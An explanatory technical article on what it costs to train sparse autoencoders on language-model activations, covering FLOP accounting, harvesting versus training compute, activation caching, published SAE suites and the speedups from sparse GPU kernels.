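# Reducing the cost of training sparse autoencoders on language models

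## What is sparse dictionary learning, and what is paid for when it is trained?

Sparse dictionary learning represents a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set called the dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to the activation vectors of language models. Each layer of a language model produces an activation vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the rest of the model computes its prediction from these vectors. Researchers use dictionary learning to try to find the directions that correspond to recognisable properties of text. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few active hidden units.

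Individual neurons, the single coordinates of a layer's activations, are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than *d* properties must let their directions overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that this overlap causes interference, which is tolerable only if few of the properties are present at once. If this explanation is right, the dictionary needs more directions than the space has dimensions,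 and any one token should use only a few of them.

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested the idea on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary of 4,096 directions. One direction responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it but only 0.13% of the model's training tokens. Only one neuron had any Arabic text among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The researchers chose this direction because it was easy to check, and the model was tiny, so the result shows that such directions can exist but not how well the typical direction behaves.

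Older dictionary learning algorithms search separately for the best sparse code of each vector, a problem that is NP-hard to solve exactly. An SAE replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs partly because they scale to billions of vectors, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover structure that the language model cannot use.

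### The equations

Let *x* be an activation vector with *d* entries and *M* the number of hidden units, or latents. *M* is the width of the dictionary. The SAE of 2023 computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre},$$

and training minimises

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has *M* rows of *d* numbers. Each row, multiplied by the centred activation, gives one latent's score (its pre-activation), and the ReLU function sets negative scores to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ has *M* columns of *d* numbers, one direction per latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the columns of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's value. The vectors $b_{pre}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets.

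The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks, which pushes latents towards zero. Training also holds every decoder column at length one. Otherwise it could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the latent values, with no gain in sparsity.

Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix to encode and decode, with the decoder as the encoder's transpose, which halves the memory for weights. Bricken and colleagues kept two matrices because they saw that latents with similar decoder directions acquire encoder rows that point further apart, which stops these latents from firing on each other's inputs. The two-matrix form became the usual one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138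 studies, still gives the common objective in this form, with a general sparsity term in place of the L1 norm.

For example, a dictionary with *d* = 2 and *M* = 4 could have decoder directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), encoder rows equal to these directions, and zero offsets. For the activation *x* = (3.4, 3.7), the pre-activations are 5, 0.5, −3.4 and −3.7. ReLU keeps the first two, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) reconstructs *x* exactly. Keeping only the larger latent gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25.

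L0 is the average number of active latents per token. If every token behaved like this one, L0 would be 2 for the exact reconstruction and 1 for the one-latent reconstruction. Researchers usually divide the error by the variance of the activations. If that variance were 25, the one-latent reconstruction would leave 1% of it unexplained, so its explained variance would be 99%.

With the L1 penalty added at λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 4.5 and the second is 0. The error is then 0.5 and the penalty 4.5, for a total of 5.0. The exact two-latent code has a loss of 5.5, and the one-latent code with the value 5 has a loss of 5.25. The penalty sets the weak latent to 0, as intended, but it also reduces the strong one by λ/2, which doubles the error at the same L0. This side effect is called activation shrinkage.

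Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage by freezing a trained SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the nonzero values. The values rose on average in ReLU SAEs but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs, which keep the *k* largest latents and need no penalty. Re-optimising closed only part of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage cannot be the only problem with the L1 penalty.

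A method's sparsity-reconstruction frontier is the lowest error it reaches at each L0. In the toy case, both codes have L0 = 1, but the code without shrinkage is on the better frontier because its error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the penalised code. The comparison is fair only at equal L0 and width, because reconstruction gets easier with more active latents and more directions to choose from.

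### What one training step computes

Training passes batches of activation vectors through the SAE and adjusts the weights after each batch. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides each training step into six computations. In the table below, *u* = *x* − $b_{pre}$ is the centred activation, *r* = $\hat{x}$ − *x* is the reconstruction error, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pre-activations, which is zero for every inactive latent.

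| Computation | Main operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | $W_{enc}\,u$ | *M* pre-activations |
| Decoder forward pass | $W_{dec}\,z$ | *d* reconstructed values |
| Latent gradient | $2\,W_{dec}^{T}\,r$ | *M* values, from which *g* follows |
| Decoder gradient | $2\,r\,z^{T}$ | a *d* × *M* matrix |
| Encoder gradient | $g\,u^{T}$ | an *M* × *d* matrix |
| Pre-bias gradient | $2r - W_{enc}^{T}\,g$ | *d* values |

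If the code treats every latent as active, the computation in each row takes about 2·*M*·*d* floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token. Multiplying a vector by an *M* × *d* matrix takes *M*·*d* multiplications and about as many additions, and the usual convention counts each multiplication and addition as two FLOPs together. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) follows the same convention for sparse vision networks. The two weight gradients are outer products, which also take 2·*M*·*d* FLOPs each, because *M*·*d* multiplications form the product and *M*·*d* additions add it to the batch's running total. The six computations together take about 12·*M*·*d* FLOPs per token.

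Mudide and colleagues reach the same total by multiplying the 2·*M*·*d* parameters in the two matrices by six FLOPs per active parameter per example, a general rule of thumb for neural networks.

With *M* = 32,768 and *d* = 2,304, the activation size of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, *M*·*d* is about 75.5 million. Each of the six computations then takes 151 million FLOPs, so each token takes 906 million. A run of 820 million tokens, the length Mudide and colleagues used, takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The offsets and the ReLU add almost nothing. The Adam optimiser adds roughly 0.02%, assuming a dozen operations per weight and a batch of 8,192 tokens, because it updates the weights only once per batch.

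The compute per token rises in proportion to the width. By this formula, the 4,096-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues needed about 25 million FLOPs per token, and their largest, with 131,072 latents, needed about 805 million. Researchers still have strong reasons to train wide dictionaries. Anthropic later trained one with 34 million latents and estimated that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at a fixed *k*.

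Most of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero, because typically only tens or hundreds of latents are active on any token. Sparse kernels, GPU routines that compute only the entries belonging to active latents, can skip most of it. But the encoder's forward pass stays dense because it must score every latent to determine which are active.

### Costs outside the FLOP count

Memory can limit training before compute does. The 151 million weights in the example take 0.6 GB at 32 bits each, or about 2.4 GB with their gradients and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. The stored pre-activations add *M* numbers for every token in the batch, which is 1.1 GB for a batch of 8,192 and 17 GB for the batch of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used in most of their experiments. They had to split their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, 512 ways.

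FLOPs also predict elapsed time poorly, especially for sparse methods, because GPUs run dense matrix products far more efficiently than scattered lookups. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), a study of language models with mostly zero weights, therefore gives two figures for training compute, one counting only the nonzero weights and one treating the model as dense. Some SAE papers now also report elapsed time. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) times each method once, over about a million tokens on eight H200 GPUs, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

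The formula can be far off. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) trained one SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and another on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both at layer 27, with 64 latents per activation dimension and the same 80 GB of text. The runs took 116 and 352 A100 GPU-hours, respectively. Qwen3-1.7B has wider activations (2,048 dimensions against 1,536), so the formula predicts that its SAE needs about 1.8 times as much compute, but it took only a third of the GPU-hours. The Qwen2.5-Math run used eight GPUs and the Qwen3 run used four, so overhead from the extra parallelism may be part of the explanation, but arithmetic in the SAE cannot explain the difference.

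Training an SAE on a language model requires first running the model to produce activations, a step called harvesting. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes 35 SAEs trained on synthetic vectors, which finished much faster than its language-model SAEs because they didn't need harvesting.

Evaluating SAEs also takes GPU time. In the same study, four of the standard tests each took 20 to 40 minutes per SAE on an H100 GPU, or 80 to 160 minutes for all four. By comparison, training the study's whole panel of language-model SAEs took about 48 H100-hours.

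Tuning multiplies the resources needed for training. With an L1 penalty, a researcher cannot set L0 in advance, so one who wants 50 active latents has to train at several values of λ and see which comes closest. For their ReLU baseline, Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ, four learning rates and two schedules for reviving latents that had stopped firing. A full grid of those settings would be 40 runs.

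Damage to the features themselves is the hardest loss to detect, because the reconstruction error may not reflect it. Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary into separate blocks and use one block per input. In their SAEs, 5 to 10% of the decoder directions had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the dictionary, while an ordinary TopK SAE had none. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on inputs that a more specific latent has taken over. In the extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal no structure. A low error therefore does not rule out such failures, and which measures detect them is a separate question.

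### What counts as a saving

A method saves compute if it reaches the same quality with less compute, after accounting for any extra memory, elapsed time, activation harvesting, tuning or evaluation it needs, and for any loss in feature quality. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language-model training, scores one of its tasks in nearly this way. Entrants minimise training FLOPs per token while keeping the model's validation error under a fixed threshold and staying within limits on parameters, peak memory and the pool of training data.

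SAE papers often compare methods at matched width (the same number of latents) or matched FLOPs (the same arithmetic per token), and the two comparisons can favor different methods. The block-structured SAEs of Mudide and colleagues had lower error than a TopK SAE at matched FLOPs but higher error at matched width. To show that a method with lower error at equal FLOPs also saves compute, researchers need to train it at smaller budgets, find the budget at which its error equals the baseline's, and check that the resulting dictionary is as useful as the baseline's.

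## When does running the language model cost more than training the autoencoder?

Making SAE training more efficient doesn't reduce the compute needed to harvest activations. If running the subject model, the language model under study, takes *H* FLOPs per token and training the SAE takes *S*, then eliminating *S* would still leave *H*. Improvements to SAE training therefore can't speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1 + *S*/*H*. If *H* and *S* are equal, they can at most halve the total.

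### Gemma 2 2B at layer 12

Harvesting activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B takes about as much compute as training a dense SAE with 94,000 latents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's open suite of SAEs, lists the model with 26 layers and 2.6 billion parameters. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per weight per token. Layers are numbered from zero, so harvesting at layer 12 runs 13 layers, half the model, and takes about 2.6 GFLOPs per token. The dense SAE formula, 12·*M*·*d* with *d* = 2,304, gives the same figure when *M* is about 94,000.

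This estimate is somewhat too high because the parameter count includes the embedding table, which has 590 million weights (2,304 for each of 256,000 vocabulary entries). The model only looks up rows in this table, so these weights add no arithmetic. The other 2.02 billion weights are in the layers, and running half of them takes 2.02 GFLOPs per token. This lowers the break-even width to about 73,000 latents. If sparse kernels remove all of the SAE's arithmetic except the encoder's forward pass, the SAE needs only 2·*M*·*d* FLOPs per token, and the break-even width is about 440,000 latents (564,000 if the embedding table is counted). Computing attention scores, which have no weights of their own, would increase the harvesting compute by roughly 5% for texts of 1,024 tokens.

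The table applies the same arithmetic to four widths. None of these figures is a measurement.

| Width (*M*) | SAE cost, all steps dense (GFLOPs per token) | Harvesting's share of the total | SAE cost, only encoder forward pass dense (GFLOPs per token) | Harvesting's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.45 | 82% | 0.08 | 96% |
| 65,536 | 1.81 | 53% | 0.30 | 87% |
| 131,072 | 3.62 | 36% | 0.60 | 77% |
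| 1,048,576 | 29.0 | 7% | 4.83 | 29% |

A better SAE architecture can save at most 18% of the total arithmetic for a single SAE with 16,384 latents on this layer. It can save much more at a million latents, though with sparse kernels, harvesting activations already makes up 29% of the remaining arithmetic.

The break-even width rises with depth and with the size of the subject model. Harvesting from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B takes a full forward pass, which doubles the harvesting compute and raises the dense break-even to about 146,000 latents. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of *d*, while the compute for an SAE of fixed width grows only in proportion to *d*. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where *d* is 3,584, the dense break-even is near 190,000 latents.

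*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) provides a check on this arithmetic with estimated running times for crosscoders, which are dictionaries that reconstruct the activations of several models or layers together, in this case a base model and its chat-tuned version. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, collecting the activations took about 8 hours per model on an H100 GPU, and training one crosscoder took about 10 hours on an A100, a slower GPU. Each crosscoder needs activations from two models, so collecting them took about 16 hours, longer than training even though it ran on the faster GPU. A second crosscoder could be trained on the same stored activations without collecting them again.

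### Streaming the activations or storing them

Researchers can either stream activations to an SAE or cache them. With streaming, the subject model runs during training and fills a buffer in memory, overwriting it once the SAE has used the activations. With caching, the subject model runs once beforehand and writes its activations to disk. Either way, the activations need shuffling, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and a batch of them would be unrepresentative. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within groups of about a million activations. They guessed a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not test this.

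Streaming needs almost no disk space, but each new training run pays for the subject model again and has to find room for it in GPU memory. Caching pays for the subject model once and then needs storage. For 500 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the activations take

$$5\times10^{8}\ \text{tokens} \times 2{,}304\ \text{numbers} \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 2.3\ \text{TB}$$

at 16 bits per number, and twice that at 32 bits. Storing the output of all 26 layers at 16 bits would take about 60 TB.

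Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations at 32 bits, and eight billion tokens from a single place in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 TiB. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The ratio depends on the model and infrastructure, and the estimate comes from a company with its own data centres. They list three circumstances that favour streaming: a hard limit on disk space, disks that are too slow, and knowing every hyperparameter in advance. In the last case, all the SAEs can train in parallel on one stream, so the activations are needed only once.

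An SAE is a very shallow network that takes in a large vector for every token, so slow disks can hold up training. One activation vector from Gemma 2 9B takes 14 kB at 32 bits, so 1 GiB holds only about 75,000 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep a single SAE on that model busy, and several times that when they trained SAEs with different sparsity settings at once. They solved this with servers that read each batch from disk and pass it to every training job working on the same layer. Jobs running at different speeds then receive the data in different orders, and some receive different data, which the team accepted in exchange for the speed.

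Compression reduces the storage that cached activations need. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, a kind of dictionary that spans all the layers of a model. The authors found that reading cached activations was faster than computing them during training, but writing the cache took extra time, so caching saves time only after the activations have been reused a certain number of times. Several machines can write parts of the cache at once, which lowers that number. Storing each value in 8 bits and then compressing the files reduced the space needed by a factor of up to 3.6. In the largest run, on 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B, the cache shrank from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. But rounding to 8 bits introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5% into the stored activations, which is a lot because the dictionary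 is trained to reconstruct them and judged on its own reconstruction error.

### One harvest for many dictionaries

One pass through the subject model computes every layer's activations, so collecting them takes much less compute per SAE when a project trains many SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. In Gemma 2 2B, a full pass takes 4.05 GFLOPs per token and produces 78 of these vectors, so each vector takes about 52 million FLOPs. Training a 16,384-latent SAE with dense arithmetic takes 453 million FLOPs per token, nearly nine times as much. Each stored vector can also train SAEs of several widths and sparsities, which further reduces the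 collection compute per SAE.

Collecting activations from the language model sets a minimum on the compute needed per autoencoder. That minimum is high for a researcher who wants one autoencoder at one layer and low for a team that builds a full suite. The published suites allow a rough test of this.

### What the large suites spent

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, counting each combination of model, layer, place and width once, or more than 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels separately. Each SAE trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and the stored activations at about 20 PiB. Google DeepMind's announcement (2024) put the compute at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute.

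The dense formula closely reproduces the first figure. Applying 12·*M*·*d* to the published list of widths, layers and token counts, with five sparsity levels for each entry, gives about 5.9 × 10²² FLOPs. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, so training the SAEs takes 19% as much compute, excluding tuning runs. Harvesting activations once per subject model, at the full 16 billion tokens for the two smaller models, would add about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or roughly 1% of the SAE training compute.

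Caching kept the compute for harvesting activations low. Streaming activations separately for each SAE would have taken 8.3 GFLOPs per token at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 5.6 for training a 131,072-latent SAE. Compute would have more than doubled for most of the suite's SAEs on that model.

Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The first suite used about a fifth of the storage and had hundreds of billions of parameters. These storage and parameter counts don't translate directly into compute, because the FLOPs also depend on how many tokens each dictionary was trained on and how much arithmetic the sparse kernels skipped.

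Less has been published about other suites. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them by coverage but not by training compute. Llama Scope, one of the five, has dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents at four places in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, for a total of 256 dictionaries. Sharing the harvest of activations matters here too, because a pass to the middle of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 7 GFLOPs per token by the same arithmetic as before, slightly more than one dense training step for the wider dictionary.

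He and colleagues, at Alibaba, trained a suite of SAEs on three Qwen3 models with 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs. They used 5 billion tokens for the 1.7B model, 7 billion for the 4B model and 9 billion for the 8B model, but do not report GPU-hours. For the smallest model they trained 336 SAEs, covering two widths and two sparsities at three places in each of 28 layers. By the dense formula, training these took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a hundred times the compute of a single harvest. For the 8B model they had released SAEs for only the first nine layers, and they list the expense of training and evaluation as a limitation.

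Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Although it is about half as wide as Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, the team ran out of compute before the reconstruction error had converged. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the formula gives only the FLOPs per dimension. For every thousand dimensions, the run would take about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs with dense arithmetic, or 1.3 × 10²¹ if only the encoder's forward pass were dense. Even for a thousand dimensions, the dense figure is almost five times that for the whole Qwen3-1.7B part of the Alibaba suite.

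### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing one vector. A cross-layer transcoder has an encoder at every layer, and each latent can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers use both for circuit tracing, which follows how features in early layers lead to features in later layers and finally to the model's prediction.

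Cross-layer transcoders have a decoder for every pair of layers, so both their parameters and their dense FLOPs grow with the square of the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The team used sparse kernels to bring the FLOPs back to roughly linear growth, but the weights still had to fit in memory, so they split the decoders across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

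Draye and colleagues give actual times, on a machine with eight H100 GPUs:

| Subject model | Latents per layer | Training tokens | Elapsed time | GPU-hours | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 209 million | 5 h 04 min | 41 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65,536 | 307 million | 17 h 35 min | 141 | 75% |

The GPU-hours are the elapsed time multiplied by eight. They cover the final configurations, not the runs that led to them.

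By the paper's formula, the Llama transcoder has about 18 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it describes. At six FLOPs per parameter, training it with dense arithmetic takes about 110 GFLOPs per token, while a full pass through Llama 3.2 1B takes about 2. Harvesting activations is therefore under 2% of the arithmetic, even if they are used to train only one dictionary. If sparse kernels handled everything except the 16 encoders' forward passes, training would take about 4.3 GFLOPs per token, and harvesting would be nearly a third of the total.

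## How much do sparse kernels save?

Sparse kernels can remove up to five-sixths of the arithmetic in an SAE training step. They usually save a smaller share of the time, because a GPU also has to read weights from memory and exchange data with other GPUs.

### The two kernels and the sixfold limit

Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels for their TopK SAEs. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse matrix. For a batch of *B* tokens, the latent values form a *B* × *M* matrix with only *k* nonzero entries in each row. To reconstruct a token, the kernel multiplies each active latent's decoder column by the latent's value and adds up the *k* results. This takes 2·*k*·*d* FLOPs per token instead of 2·*M*·*d*. The same kernel computes the decoder gradient by multiplying the dense reconstruction errors by the sparse latent values, and the encoder gradient by multiplying the sparse pre-activation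 gradients by the dense centred activations.

The latent gradient needs a different kernel because the decoder matrix and the reconstruction error are both dense. Their full product has *M* values, but training needs only the *k* values for active latents. The kernel therefore takes a list of their positions and computes only those values. Each one requires a dot product between the error and a decoder column, so this step also takes 2·*k*·*d* FLOPs.

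Neither kernel handles the pre-bias gradient. Every token shares the same $b_{pre}$, so training needs only its gradient summed over the batch. Gao and colleagues add up the pre-activation gradients of all the tokens and multiply the sum by the encoder matrix once, which takes 2·*M*·*d* FLOPs for the whole batch.

For *M* = 65,536, *d* = 2,304, *k* = 32 and a batch of 131,072 tokens, the FLOPs per token are:

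| Computation | Method | All dense (millions) | With kernels (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | dense product | 302 | 302 |
| Decoder forward pass | dense-by-sparse product | 302 | 0.15 |
| Latent gradient | product at chosen positions | 302 | 0.15 |
| Decoder gradient | dense-by-sparse product | 302 | 0.15 |
| Encoder gradient | dense-by-sparse product | 302 | 0.15 |
| Pre-bias gradient | sum over the batch first | 302 | 0.002 |
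| Total | | 1,812 | 302.6 |

The saving is a factor of 5.99. In general it is

$$\frac{12Md}{2Md + 8kd + 2Md/B} = \frac{6}{1 + 4k/M + 1/B},$$

which approaches 6 as the dictionary gets wider and the batch larger. Making the SAE sparser hardly helps, because the encoder's forward pass already accounts for 99.8% of the remaining arithmetic. At *k* = 128 the factor is still 5.95.

The encoder still has to score every latent before TopK can pick the *k* largest, and the GPU has to store all these scores, called pre-activations, until then. In this example they take up about a thousand times as much memory as the values and positions of the 32 active latents. Gao and colleagues found that, in practice, the encoder's forward pass accounted for much of the compute and the pre-activations for much of the memory.

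They also write that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs, which is more than the sixfold limit allows. That comparison is for their largest autoencoders, which did not fit on one GPU. It reflects how they divided the work between GPUs as well as the kernels, so it does not measure what sparse arithmetic saves on a single GPU.

### Timings of training steps

The more recent *Flex SAE Kernels*, a code release from the Russian technology company T-Tech, compares the time per training step of sparse kernels with that of compiled PyTorch code. The SAE tested has 65,536 latents and is trained on 2,304-dimensional activations.

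| *k* | Compiled PyTorch | Sparse kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.79 ms | 5.58 ms | 1.6× |
| 64 | 11.75 ms | 6.34 ms | 1.9× |
| 128 | 18.88 ms | 7.96 ms | 2.4× |

Peak memory was the same for both, at about 2.9 GiB.

The baseline probably skips inactive latents too. Its time more than doubles between *k* = 32 and *k* = 128, whereas a dense decoder's time would hardly change because its arithmetic does not depend on *k*. T-Tech's example code for a related loss also looks up only the active decoder directions. The table therefore probably compares a well-written sparse kernel with an ordinary sparse lookup, and the gain over fully dense training could be larger.

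Step time with the kernel fits a straight line, at about 4.8 ms plus 0.025 ms for each active latent. With the compiled code, it is about 5.4 ms plus 0.105 ms for each active latent. The kernel thus cuts the time per active latent to about a quarter but leaves nearly all of the fixed time, which presumably includes the encoder's forward pass. At *k* = 32, even a decoder that took no time would only shorten the kernel's step from 5.6 to about 4.8 ms.

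T-Tech does not report the GPU or batch size used for these timings. The memory figure also looks too low for a complete training step in 32-bit precision, since the two weight matrices, their gradients and Adam's running averages take up 4.5 GiB. The benchmark may have used lower precision or left out the optimiser, so the ratios may not carry over to a full training run.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind this code, compared its kernel with the one OpenAI released. Its kernel computes the reconstruction error inside the decoder kernel instead of in a separate operation. At *k* = 128 and a batch of 64 tokens, this reduced the step time from 10.48 to 9.92 ms, or about 5%, with the same peak memory. The small batch may hide some of the difference between the kernels, because Adam updates every weight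 at every step, however few tokens the batch contains.

Speedups are much larger when only the decoder is timed. *Flash-SAE* (2026), a single developer's set of kernels, made the decoder 13.6 times faster than standard PyTorch on an RTX 4070, a consumer GPU, with 65,536 latents, 4,096-dimensional activations, *k* = 64 and a batch of 1,024. The full forward pass became only 1.78 times faster. The encoder and decoder each take half of the arithmetic in a dense forward pass, so speeding up the decoder 13.6 times would make the full pass 1.86 times faster, and removing the decoder entirely would at most double the speed.

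*Flash-SAE* also selects the top *k* latents inside the encoder kernel, so it never stores the full set of pre-activations. It cut memory use by 97% for the decoder but by only 25% for the whole forward pass. The developer expects training to be nearly twice as fast, but the published 1.78× speedup covers only the forward pass. Four of the six computations in a training step belong to the backward pass, so the speedup for training could be quite different.

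### Why less arithmetic does not save as much time

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. A dense matrix product loads a block of weights and uses it for many tokens, whereas a sparse lookup fetches one decoder column and performs only two operations on each number in it. With 128 active latents and a batch of 8,192 tokens, the decoder's forward pass makes about a million of these fetches. With 32-bit numbers and *d* = 2,304, they add up to 9.7 GB, although the whole decoder of 65,536 latents is only 0.6 GB.

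Gao and colleagues reduced this traffic by storing the decoder matrix transposed, so that each latent's direction is contiguous in memory. They also fused several operations into single kernels, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

Draye and colleagues measured when sparse decoding becomes faster than dense decoding in their cross-layer transcoders. On 2,048-dimensional activations at 16 bits, the two were equally fast at about 20 active latents for a width of 16,384, 50 for 32,768 and 100 for 65,536. At the largest width, sparse decoding with about 100 active latents takes as long as dense decoding even though it does only about 1/650 of the arithmetic. Sparse decoding saves the most time for wide dictionaries with few active latents.

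Dense arithmetic can use the hardware well. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 ms on eight TPU v3 chips, which are Google's AI processors, and reported using 50.8% of peak FLOPs. The dense formula gives about 52% if the activations came from Gemma 2 9B and each chip peaks at about 123 trillion FLOPs per second. This match suggests that they counted all six computations as dense.

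### When the number of active latents varies

A TopK SAE has exactly *k* active latents for every token, so a program can store a batch in two *B* × *k* tables, one for positions and one for values, and allocate the memory in advance. JumpReLU, the activation function in Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold, so one token may have 20 active latents and the next 200.

A kernel can handle this by first counting the active latents of each token. A running total of the counts gives the position where each token's entries begin in one long list. If three tokens have 3, 1 and 4 active latents, their entries start at positions 0, 3 and 4, and the list needs room for 8. The CPU needs that total to reserve the memory, so it must wait for the GPU to finish counting. Normally the CPU queues work well ahead of the GPU, and this interruption can use up much of the time that the sparse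 product saves.

The alternative is to reserve a fixed number of places, such as 512, for each token. This wastes little memory, since 512 values and positions for each of 8,192 tokens take 34 MB. But if a token has more than 512 active latents, the kernel drops the extra ones without an error message, and the reconstruction is wrong. Checking for overflow makes the CPU wait again, though the program still avoids the separate counting pass.

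A JumpReLU dictionary often starts training with many active latents and becomes sparse only gradually. Draye and colleagues begin with dense decoding, monitor L0 in each batch and switch to sparse decoding once L0 falls below the break-even point. In their run on Llama 3.2 1B, L0 had dropped below 100 by a third of the way through training, so the sparse kernel gave no benefit early in the run.

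Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, avoid the monitoring by directly setting the total number of active latents per token across all the layers of a cross-layer transcoder. But they reduce this number from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training, so their sparse kernel also does more computation at the start.

### Splitting a wide autoencoder over many GPUs

When several GPUs train one SAE, each can keep a full copy and process different tokens (data parallelism), or each can hold a share of the latents and process the same tokens. With full copies, the GPUs have to combine their gradients at every step. For 131,072 latents and 3,584-dimensional activations, the gradients take up 3.8 GB at 32 bits. If the GPUs split the latents, they can add up their partial reconstructions, which take up 59 MB for a batch of 4,096 tokens.

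Lieberum and colleagues split the latents for every width above 16,384. For the smallest SAEs they used data parallelism, because copying the activations from the host computer to the chips took longer than the update.

Splitting the latents complicates TopK, since the *k* largest scores may lie on any of the GPUs. Gao and colleagues had the GPUs share their candidates to find the overall top *k*, and kept the messages small by limiting how many candidates each GPU could send. With the 16-million-latent dictionary split 512 ways, each GPU scored about 32,768 latents. Large batches were very important for reducing the overhead. Two common ways of dividing large networks, pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism, did not apply because an SAE has so few layers.

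Zhuo and colleagues kept the encoder split by latent but divided the decoder along the activation dimension, so that each GPU reconstructs its own slice of every activation vector. The GPUs then exchange only the active latents and no longer have to add up full reconstructions. The researchers timed a training step for a transcoder on Qwen3-8B, using 128 GPUs and a batch of 8,192 tokens:

| Decoder | Compute, including memory access | Communication | Whole step | Speedup |
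|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, split by latent | 0.800 s | 0.224 s | 1.025 s | 1.0× |
| Dense, split by activation dimension | 0.451 s | 0.101 s | 0.552 s | 1.9× |
| Sparse, copying the active columns first | 0.334 s | 0.102 s | 0.436 s | 2.4× |
| Sparse, with lookup and summing fused | 0.281 s | 0.074 s | 0.355 s | 2.9× |

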